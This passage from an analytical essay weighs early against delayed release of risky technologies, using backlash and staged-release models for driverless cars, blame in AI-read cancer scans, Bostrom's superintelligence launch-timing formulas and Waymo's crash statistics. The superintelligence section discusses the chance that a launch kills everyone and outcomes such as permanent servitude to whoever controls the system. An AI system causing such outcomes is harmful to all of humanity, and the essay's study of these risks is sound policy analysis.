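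A backlash that only delays the cars is less serious. If they return in 2040, nearly perfect and as popular as in RAND's late scenario, they save 580,000 lives by 2070, the same number as if the government had waited. Early release then can't do worse than waiting, however likely the backlash is.

If the backlash lasts longer and the cars save only L thousand lives by 2070, early release is better if

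b < 520/(1,100 − L)

If the cars return in 2050 and save 300,000 lives, the limit is 65 per cent. Some reactions last longer. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public opinion took more than forty years to recover, according to *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026). A forty-year delay would bring the cars back in 2060. If they saved 100,000 people in the remaining decade, the limit would be 52 per cent, not much higher than the limit for a permanent ban.

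Companies have sometimes reacted to crashes long before the public forgets them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) mentions that Uber suspended testing within nine days of its fatal crash. It also compares the number of driverless car incident reports in the six months before and after 17 events, including three fatal crashes, and finds no statistically significant change after any of them. These counts don't measure how many people died because of a pause, but a short pause would do little to weaken the case for early release.

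Kalra's middle ground can be the best policy if the risk of a backlash falls quickly as the cars improve. In this example, the figures for late release and for early release without a backlash are RAND's, and the others are invented:

| Release | Lives saved without a backlash | Chance that a backlash ends the technology | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,100,000 | 40% | 660,000 |
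| Intermediate | 900,000 | 15% | 765,000 |
| Late | 580,000 | 5% | 551,000 |

If the chance of a backlash after early release were 25 per cent, early release would save 825,000 lives and again be the best option. The RAND model can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model how a backlash spreads. In their equations, people adjust their trust in an AI system in response to other people's trust, their own initial views and current controversy. Controversy in turn depends on trust and on memories of earlier controversy. In a simplified version that ignores trust, each period's excess controversy is a fixed multiple of the last period's. Over ten periods, a shock shrinks to about a third of its original size if the multiple is 0.9, but grows by more than 60 per cent if it is 1.05.

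The same accident can therefore fade from attention in one society and lead to the collapse of trust in another. Lai and colleagues find that a society with high trust isn't necessarily stable, and one with little trust can be. But their model measures only perceptions, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would die if trust collapsed, and they have not estimated its parameters for driverless cars. RAND's model counts deaths but leaves out the possibility that the public turns against the cars.

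### How safe is safe enough

A threshold for release needs a standard of comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines two. Positive risk balance, a common standard, requires a driverless car to carry a lower risk of injury and death than a human-driven one. GAMAB, a French acronym, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated* (2025) explains that UN and EU rules require the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline.

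"Safer than a human driver" can still mean many things. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends comparing the cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road, and checking whether they put pedestrians at greater risk. A regulator could also compare them only with sober drivers. Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of the carmaker Daimler, said the public would not tolerate driverless cars even if they caused only a tenth as many deaths as ordinary ones, and that the cars would have to be a hundred times better.

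Whatever the threshold, it is hard to show before release that a car has reached it. Templeton's figures imply that human drivers kill someone about once every 80 million miles. A driverless car exactly as dangerous would have a 78 per cent chance of driving 20 million miles, roughly Waymo's total by 2020, without killing anyone. It would take about 240 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the car was safer than a human driver, and far more to show that it was 10 per cent safer. RAND's early release in 2020 would therefore have depended on a guess about whether the cars met the threshold. Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more frequent, but a car that has fewer minor crashes may not have fewer fatal ones.

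Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for determining whether a car had passed. If the only way to get enough evidence is to let the cars drive, a strict demand for proof can amount to a ban. A regulator can avoid this by approving a small number of cars at first.

### Releasing in stages

A small release gives engineers time to find faults before many people are harmed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this reasoning for AI models, which developers can first offer to a few users through a service that is easy to update or shut down. Many of the experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) agreed that this would help, but some warned that certain dangers appear only at a larger scale or with more varied users, so a successful trial could give false assurance. For example, a trial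 of a few dozen driverless taxis might never block an ambulance, even if thousands of them would do so every day.

People can learn about a new technology by using it more, which economists call learning by doing, or by observing its effects over time at the present scale, which they call learning by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a company decides how fast to expand and a regulator can tax or limit the expansion. The company may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly, so it tends to expand too fast. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants.

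Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by limiting the speed of expansion and revising the limit as evidence comes in. In their model, a company expands more slowly than the limit only when caution is also good for society, so its slower expansion does no harm. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later, whereas it might be tempted to abandon other policies with the same guarantee.

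The argument for caution in this model depends on the assumption that nobody can reduce the use of a technology once it has spread. The system from the first section had an 80 per cent chance of saving a net 400 lives a year and a 20 per cent chance of losing 200. If a full release is irreversible, it saves an expected 280 lives a year, or 2,800 in ten years. A one-year trial at a tenth of the scale saves an expected 28. If the trial reveals whether the system works, the government can then expand it or drop it, saving an expected 320 lives a year for the next nine years. The total is 2,908, which is 108 more than with the full release.

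But if the government can withdraw the system after a year, full release saves 280 lives in the first year and then 320 a year, a total of 3,160, and the trial is a waste of time. A backlash can change this again. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it out, since a ban is a reduction in use and their model does not allow one. Suppose a first year at full scale carries a 20 per cent risk of a permanent ban at the end of the year, and the trial carries a risk of 2 per cent:

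| | Full release | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| No backlash | 3,160 | 2,908 |
| Backlash possible only in the first year | 2,584 | 2,850 |
| Backlash also possible (20%) in the year the trial expands | 2,584 | 2,349 |

Staged release helps if people get used to the system while it is small, but it does worse than full release if it only postpones the same outcry until the system expands. A good model of staged release would need evidence about which of these happens, and none of the models described here includes any.

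Other models of timing have different gaps. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a technology more slowly if a disaster would do more damage. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that the regulator in their model has to know the size of the damage in advance, and considers what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in steps, as the standard example of staged release. The paper models whether holding back an AI model gives defenders time to prepare before attackers find a substitute, so it concerns deliberate misuse more than accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled when to launch superintelligence, but a failure in that case could leave nobody to react.

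### When the clinic takes the blame

All these models assume somebody is willing to deploy the system. But a company or hospital that gets the blame for a system's errors and little credit for its successes may refuse to deploy it, even if it saves lives. Lehner and Yeo, of the non-profit MITRE Corporation, model this with the example of a clinic that uses AI to read cancer scans.

They compare the clinic's decision about each patient with the decision it would have made without the AI. Of every 1,000 patients in their illustration, 200 have cancer. The doctor alone finds 145 of the cancers and misses 55. With the AI she finds 160 and misses 40. She reaches the same conclusion either way for 805 of the 1,000 patients. The other 195 are the counterfactual cases:

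| Effect of the AI | Patients per 1,000 | Chance of discovery | Extra value to the clinic if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer she would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 |
| Leads her to miss a cancer | 10 | 80% | −30 |
| Causes a false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 |
| Prevents a false alarm | 90 | 1% | +5 |

Every result also has an ordinary value to the clinic, however the doctor reached it. Finding a cancer is worth 2, missing one −10, a false alarm −1 and a correct all-clear 1. The expected value of using the AI is

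Σ pU + Σ pdC

where p is the probability of each case, U its ordinary value, d the chance that somebody discovers the AI's role, and C the extra value if they do. The first sum is 0.40 and the second about −0.25. This gives the figure of 0.15 from the first section, which is below the 0.18 for the doctor working alone.

Nearly all the loss comes from the 10 cancers the doctor misses because of the AI. The clinic can expect to discover the AI's role in eight of these, but in only one of every 100 extra cancers the AI helps to find. The result is close. The clinic would gain from using the AI if the chance of discovering an AI-caused miss were 70 per cent instead of 80, or if the penalty were 26 instead of 30. It would also gain if it reviewed enough of its successes to discover about a quarter of the cancers that only the AI had found.

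These figures measure the clinic's interests, not society's. Even the rise from 0.18 to 0.40 reflects how much the clinic values each result, and the clinic fears missed cancers partly because patients sue. Much of the money it loses in a lawsuit goes to the patient or her family, so a utilitarian should not count it as an equal loss to society. The direct benefit to patients is 15 fewer missed cancers per 1,000, and they lose that benefit if the clinic gives up the AI to avoid blame.

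Lehner and Yeo also show that how people use a system affects how much blame it attracts. Suppose a parole board replaces one program for predicting crime with a more accurate one. If the new program recommends releasing someone whom the old one would have kept in prison, and he commits a serious crime, journalists can discover the mistake. If the new program keeps a dangerous man in prison whom the old one would have released, nobody sees the crime this prevented, so the news about the new program will be almost entirely bad. Running both programs side by side also exposes the old program's mistakes.

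In their simulations of the clinic, patients do best when the doctor and the AI tend to make different mistakes and each decides the cases they are most sure about. But when their mistakes differ, the AI also causes more missed cancers, so this arrangement can be the worst for the clinic. One solution is to let the AI confirm cancers but never rule them out on its own. This almost eliminates the clinic's losses from blame, and the benefit is still 61 per cent greater than if the AI made every decision. Driverless cars have no equally simple solution, because a car can't leave every decision not to brake to a human.

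Dawid and Muehlheusser (2019), in *Smart products*, model how liability for crashes affects when a company launches a driverless car. A single company invests in the car's safety, chooses the launch date and pays a fixed share of the damage from crashes. Using data from the US car market, they find that a higher share makes the cars safer in the long run but delays their launch. A higher share also makes the cars less safe in the early years, because the company has less reason to invest in safety while it expects few sales. If the share is above 29 per cent, the company never develops the car.

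Dawid and Muehlheusser find that society does better with low liability and a minimum standard of safety at launch, which makes the company invest sooner. RAND's model doesn't include this reason for a release threshold. But customers in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model respond only to the cars' price, their accident rate and how liability is shared, so a single shocking crash doesn't affect sales. If such crashes can close the market, the best standard may be higher than it is in their model.

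## Models of when to launch superintelligence

The case for early release involves the most lives when it is applied to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could cure both, each day of delay would lead to more than five times as many deaths as occur on the roads in a year in Lin's example, but superintelligence might also kill everyone.

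*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Other writers have compared a launch to Russian roulette, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

### Launching now or never

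Because everyone now alive would eventually die anyway, Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that if it succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching now gives people more years than never launching if

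(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, people have a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years. That is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. The general formula is

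x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by the risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m₀ 1/40 and m₁ 1/1,400. If life after the launch were twice as good but lasted only 60 years, the limit would be 67 per cent.

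### How long to wait

A government could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If the launch takes place then, people can expect to live for

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch, and the second is the time they can expect after it, allowing for the chance that they die before or during it. The total is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

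(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting only costs years of life. The table gives the results for different rates of progress, with the delays taken from Bostrom's paper:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
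| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 per cent. Another year of research would cut that chance by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and about four in five of them would have survived the launch. Long delays are unnecessary when progress is very fast and usually pointless when it is very slow.

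These results are based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, and the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33. He then supposes that life would be twice as good after a successful launch, and finally that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, which suggests that they value extra years less.

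In this table each row adds an assumption to the one above. Bostrom's formulas give the limits, and the delays are for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year:

| Assumptions | Limit for launching now rather than never | Best delay from 20% risk | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
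| Extra years add less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A modest discount rate therefore cuts the 97 per cent figure by more than half. A utilitarian has no obvious reason to discount well-being merely because it comes later, but someone choosing for herself might.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that.

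In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research until then cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause after those five years is about four months. If developers could build the system at once, doing so and then pausing for 1.3 years would be better still. This result depends on Bostrom's assumption of a burst of safety progress once the system is built. If the finished system were no easier to make safe than its predecessors, developers would have less reason to hurry.

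He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers then do best by launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones. But tests are worth much less if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

### Pauses that go wrong

Nobody can simply choose the best launch date, and Bostrom lists many ways attempts to delay could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners warn of a disaster that doesn't happen, the public may ignore later warnings. A ban could move the work to less careful countries, or into military programmes if it exempts national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. Campaigns for a pause might provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining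 safety researchers.

His list ends with a temporary pause that turns into a permanent ban. People can keep postponing a launch without ever deciding against it, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. His figures are enough to work out how likely this would have to be to make a pause a mistake. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching now gives people 700 years on average, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910. If b is the probability that the pause becomes permanent, leaving people with 40 years, pausing is better if

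910(1 − b) + 40b > 700

or b is below about 24 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay of eight months adds less than one year to an average of 1,120. In that case even a 0.1 per cent chance of a permanent ban is enough to make the pause a mistake.

The risk that a pause lasts too long depends on who imposes it. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it would end when a competitor caught up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it resulted from a mass movement that had stigmatised superintelligence. A strictly enforced global ban would be most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom is more open to a short agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors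 check that their biggest data centres are idle.

One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called most of this list strawmen. The reader argued that several items describe a failed pause, such as one that lets algorithms keep improving, whereas a successful pause would stop that too and would last until there was broad agreement to end it. The complaint is reasonable, but governments have to choose between policies that might fail. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, though, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

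### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It takes a person-affecting view, considering only people who are alive now. It also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He had planned to add an analysis that included future generations, but left it out because the paper was already long.

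In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had included future people and reached a very different conclusion, that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster could support so many people that each second's delay in settling it loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Even so, a delay of ten million years loses no more than about 1 per cent of what humanity could achieve, because galaxies last for billions of years. Extinction would lose all of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

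The two papers are consistent. In the earlier one, a utilitarian who cared only about existing people also had to balance safety against speed, because those people might not live to see the benefits. But act utilitarianism, as most utilitarians understand it, counts everyone who will ever live. By the 2003 paper's figures, one more year of research is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a billion. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this means waiting about 160 years instead of eight months.

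The best delay falls to about 29 years if other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year and superintelligence would end them. This is still far longer than most of the delays in the 2026 paper, so the case for an early launch depends mainly on not counting future people.

One forum reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the case with a 20 per cent risk, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

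### What existing people want

Someone who cares only about existing people might still object to counting only the length and quality of their lives. In a comment on the forum post, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He thought the surgery analogy left out the patient's wishes.

Bostrom replied that he wasn't endorsing the person-affecting view, only working out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality. He added that concern for children favors launching later, while concern for elderly parents favors launching sooner. In his view, the analysis can inform a decision without settling who should make it. This answers part of the objection. But an elderly parent who wants her family line to continue would lose something if humanity went extinct, even if her children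 were also willing to take the risk, and Bostrom's calculation leaves out that loss.

Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments do far more for their present citizens than for possible people in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right. In the test with a sacrifice of one tenth, even fairly weak concern can change the launch date by a decade.

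The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept risks anywhere near Bostrom's limits. He expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste in a way that lets him disown the conclusion as merely what one moral view implies, and fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. Kulveit similarly worried that people would quote the surgery analogy without its limits, which Bostrom conceded was plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), an early blog post about the paper, did quote the sentence of the abstract that mentions the person-affecting view.

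Other readers questioned the outcomes in the model. If only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Some outcomes could also be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the system. If x is the probability of extinction and y is the probability of a 1,400-year life as bad as the good one is good, launching now is better than never launching only if x + 2y is below 97 per cent. If y is 20 per cent, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97 to 57 per cent.

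Several readers also thought that Bostrom had neglected other ways to live longer. He considers one case in which people become confident that medicine will soon slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting 50 years would then harm existing people less than waiting ten years does now, and a long delay could be best. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the comments he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

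### When nobody is left to react

Driverless cars kill people one crash at a time, so survivors can investigate, sue, and repair or ban the cars. If a launch killed everyone, R would be zero because nobody would be left to react. There could be no backlash to cause further deaths, and no outcry to save lives as the alarm over air bags may have done.

This makes mistaken estimates much more dangerous. If a government thinks driverless cars will save a net 400 lives a year and they instead cause a net 200 deaths, it can discover the error from crash records and withdraw them. If it thinks launching superintelligence has a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone and the true figure is 30 per cent, it may never find out. A small trial might not help, since a single superintelligent system could kill everyone.

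Bostrom notes that there may be no single moment of launch, because companies may deploy increasingly capable systems gradually. People would still be able to respond to failures of the weaker systems, which could lead to repairs or a lasting ban. The effects of public reaction would still matter a great deal, but only before the worst failure.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. A forum reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the second option horrible, and thought the first was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

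Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is only the point at which launching stops increasing life expectancy, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were the same. People who reject the survival lottery but accept driverless cars could agree with him, but an act utilitarian can't, because act utilitarianism judges actions only by their consequences.

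The people at risk also have conflicting interests. Suppose that research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. By Bostrom's formula, a patient with an average of five years left does best if the launch happens as soon as the risk is below 65 per cent, while a young adult with 60 years left does best if it waits until the risk is 13 per cent. A launch that suits the patient exposes the young adult to much more danger than she would choose, and she can't opt out.

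Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Billions of people could still vote against the launch and die as a result of it. But a majority that voted to wait would take away what may be the patient's only chance of a longer life.

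## Safety records of deployed systems

Most of the arguments so far are based on the assumption that a system saves more people than it kills. The best evidence that a real driverless system does so comes from Waymo, the only large robotaxi company that publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. This evidence is strong for injuries but much weaker for deaths.

### Crashes and injuries

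The most thorough independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

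The results varied between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | All crashes, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher | None recorded |

The Austin figure means very little, since Waymo had driven only about half a million miles there. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48 per cent lower than human drivers'.

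Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Its figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82 per cent fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

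### Building the human benchmark

Until June 2025, Waymo had to report almost every bump to the government, whereas around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To account for this, Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos. These judgements were subjective but cautious, since 39 of the 64 crashes were only "maybe" reportable. Without those 39, Waymo's crash rate would have been 88 per cent lower than the human rate, instead of 68 per cent lower.

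Waymo instead adjusts the figures for human drivers, dividing the police figures by 0.68 because it assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. In Phoenix this explains the whole difference between the two benchmarks. The adjustment raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 injury crashes per million miles to 1.96, and Waymo uses 1.95.

The same adjustment explains much less of the gap in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and the IIHS figure is 1.27, or about 1.87 after adjustment. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its benchmark but would be only 64 per cent below 1.87. Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, since its cars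 drive on those streets, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

Both comparisons leave out freeways. Even on other roads, nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets, that could explain some of their advantage. But taxis also work late, when crash rates are higher, and neither comparison adjusts for the time of day.

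Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, suggests that this explains little of their safety record. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for a utilitarian if Waymo replaces a typical mix of drivers, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, careful driver. Researchers can count crashes by drunk drivers, but nobody has good local figures for how many miles drunk people drive.

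Finally, many robotaxis are empty, including 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study. About 19 per cent of the crashes with empty cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 45 per cent of those with occupied cars. If the rate for empty cars had also been 45 per cent, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would have been about 74 per cent instead of 81 per cent. Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with air bag deployments have also fallen by 82 per cent.

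### Trips that robotaxis replace

A crash rate per mile shows how much safety improves when a robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus that runs anyway, or stayed at home, the robotaxi trip slightly increases the total risk of a crash.

Streetsblog California (2024) describes research on human-driven ride-hailing in which over half of trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or added new travel. About 30 per cent replaced public transport, and 48 Hills gives the share of entirely new trips as 5.8 per cent. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo offered no proof that it gets people out of their own cars, and that total traffic in San Francisco has risen. Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) points out that robotaxis also add traffic to already congested streets by driving around empty between passengers.

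Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent before it caused a net increase in crashes. This is a mistake, because miles that replace nothing add crashes however few they are. What matters is the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving. Let s be that share. On Waymo's figures, a million robotaxi miles bring 0.67 injury crashes and prevent 3.77s, so they reduce injuries if

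3.77s > 0.67

or s is above about 18 per cent. Waymo probably passes this test. But the benefit may be much smaller than the headline figure suggests. If every mile replaces human driving, 100 million miles prevent a net 310 injury crashes. If only a quarter do, they prevent 27.

### Why deaths are harder to establish

Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving m hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−m). This falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3, so the fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer. The rate Templeton used was slightly higher, which is why it gave 240 million. Each death along the way raises the distance:

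| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a lower death rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |
| 5 | 1.05 billion |

By June 2026, two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. The company's cars had driven less than half of the 630 million miles needed to show statistically that they are less deadly than human drivers. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 49 per cent chance of two or fewer deaths over the same distance.

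However, this test is a little unfair to Waymo. When two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have been in a fatal crash, but there is only one death. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, which is about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. The chance of two or fewer would have been about 6 per cent, close to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. However, their IIHS benchmark doesn't cover the same years or all the same cities.

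Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable one. It would be surprising if cars with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes had more fatal ones, but they could handle everyday hazards well and still fail in rare, especially deadly situations.

Waymo also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are evidence about S, the deaths the system prevents, but not about K, the deaths it causes, because they include only crashes that human drivers had.

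Waymo has probably saved lives, but perhaps only a few so far. Its cars have been in two fatal crashes, four fewer than the six expected of human drivers over the same distance. Waymo prevented four crashes only if every robotaxi mile replaced a mile of human driving. If only a quarter did, the drivers it replaced would have had about 1.5 fatal crashes, slightly fewer than Waymo's two. Claims that driverless cars save thousands of lives are forecasts about a much larger fleet.

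### Three deaths and the number newly killed

Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists three fatal crashes up to August 2026, each involving an empty Waymo car, and concludes that the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped cars, including a Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Police arrested the Tesla's driver, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.

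The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's report to the government, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into its rear corner and fell. A passing car then hit him and drove off. In the third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he made contact with a Waymo that the company said was moving at about 5 miles an hour.

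According to these early accounts, other drivers were more to blame than Waymo, but the accounts come partly from the company, and the federal reports don't assign fault. Fault also doesn't determine whether someone was newly killed. If the empty car in Tempe was on a trip no human driver would have made, the motorcyclist might have ridden on safely without the car there, which would make him newly killed even though the Waymo had done nothing wrong. If the car had replaced a human-driven taxi that would have slowed in the same place, he might have died anyway. No dataset records which of these two cases is true.

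Three people died in crashes with a Waymo, and anyone newly killed in such a crash must be among them, so K for these crashes is between zero and three. The range is wider for injury crashes. If every mile replaced human driving, Waymo's figures are consistent with anything from preventing 841 injury crashes and causing none to preventing 1,024 and causing 183.

Kallus's method of looking at separate groups doesn't narrow this range much, because no type of injury crash in Waymo's data exceeds its benchmark rate. Teoh and colleagues found 19 per cent more crashes with cyclists per mile, but this figure is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be from 62 per cent lower to almost four times as high.

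Reading individual crash reports helps more. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examined 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an air bag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. An earlier article in the newsletter, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes and found Waymo most clearly at fault in one where a front wheel came off and the passenger suffered a minor injury. The passenger would almost certainly not have been hurt in another taxi.

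Robotaxis could also cause deaths without crashing. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses. If a patient died because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, the death would count towards K but would not appear in any of these crash rates.

### Why one company's record doesn't transfer

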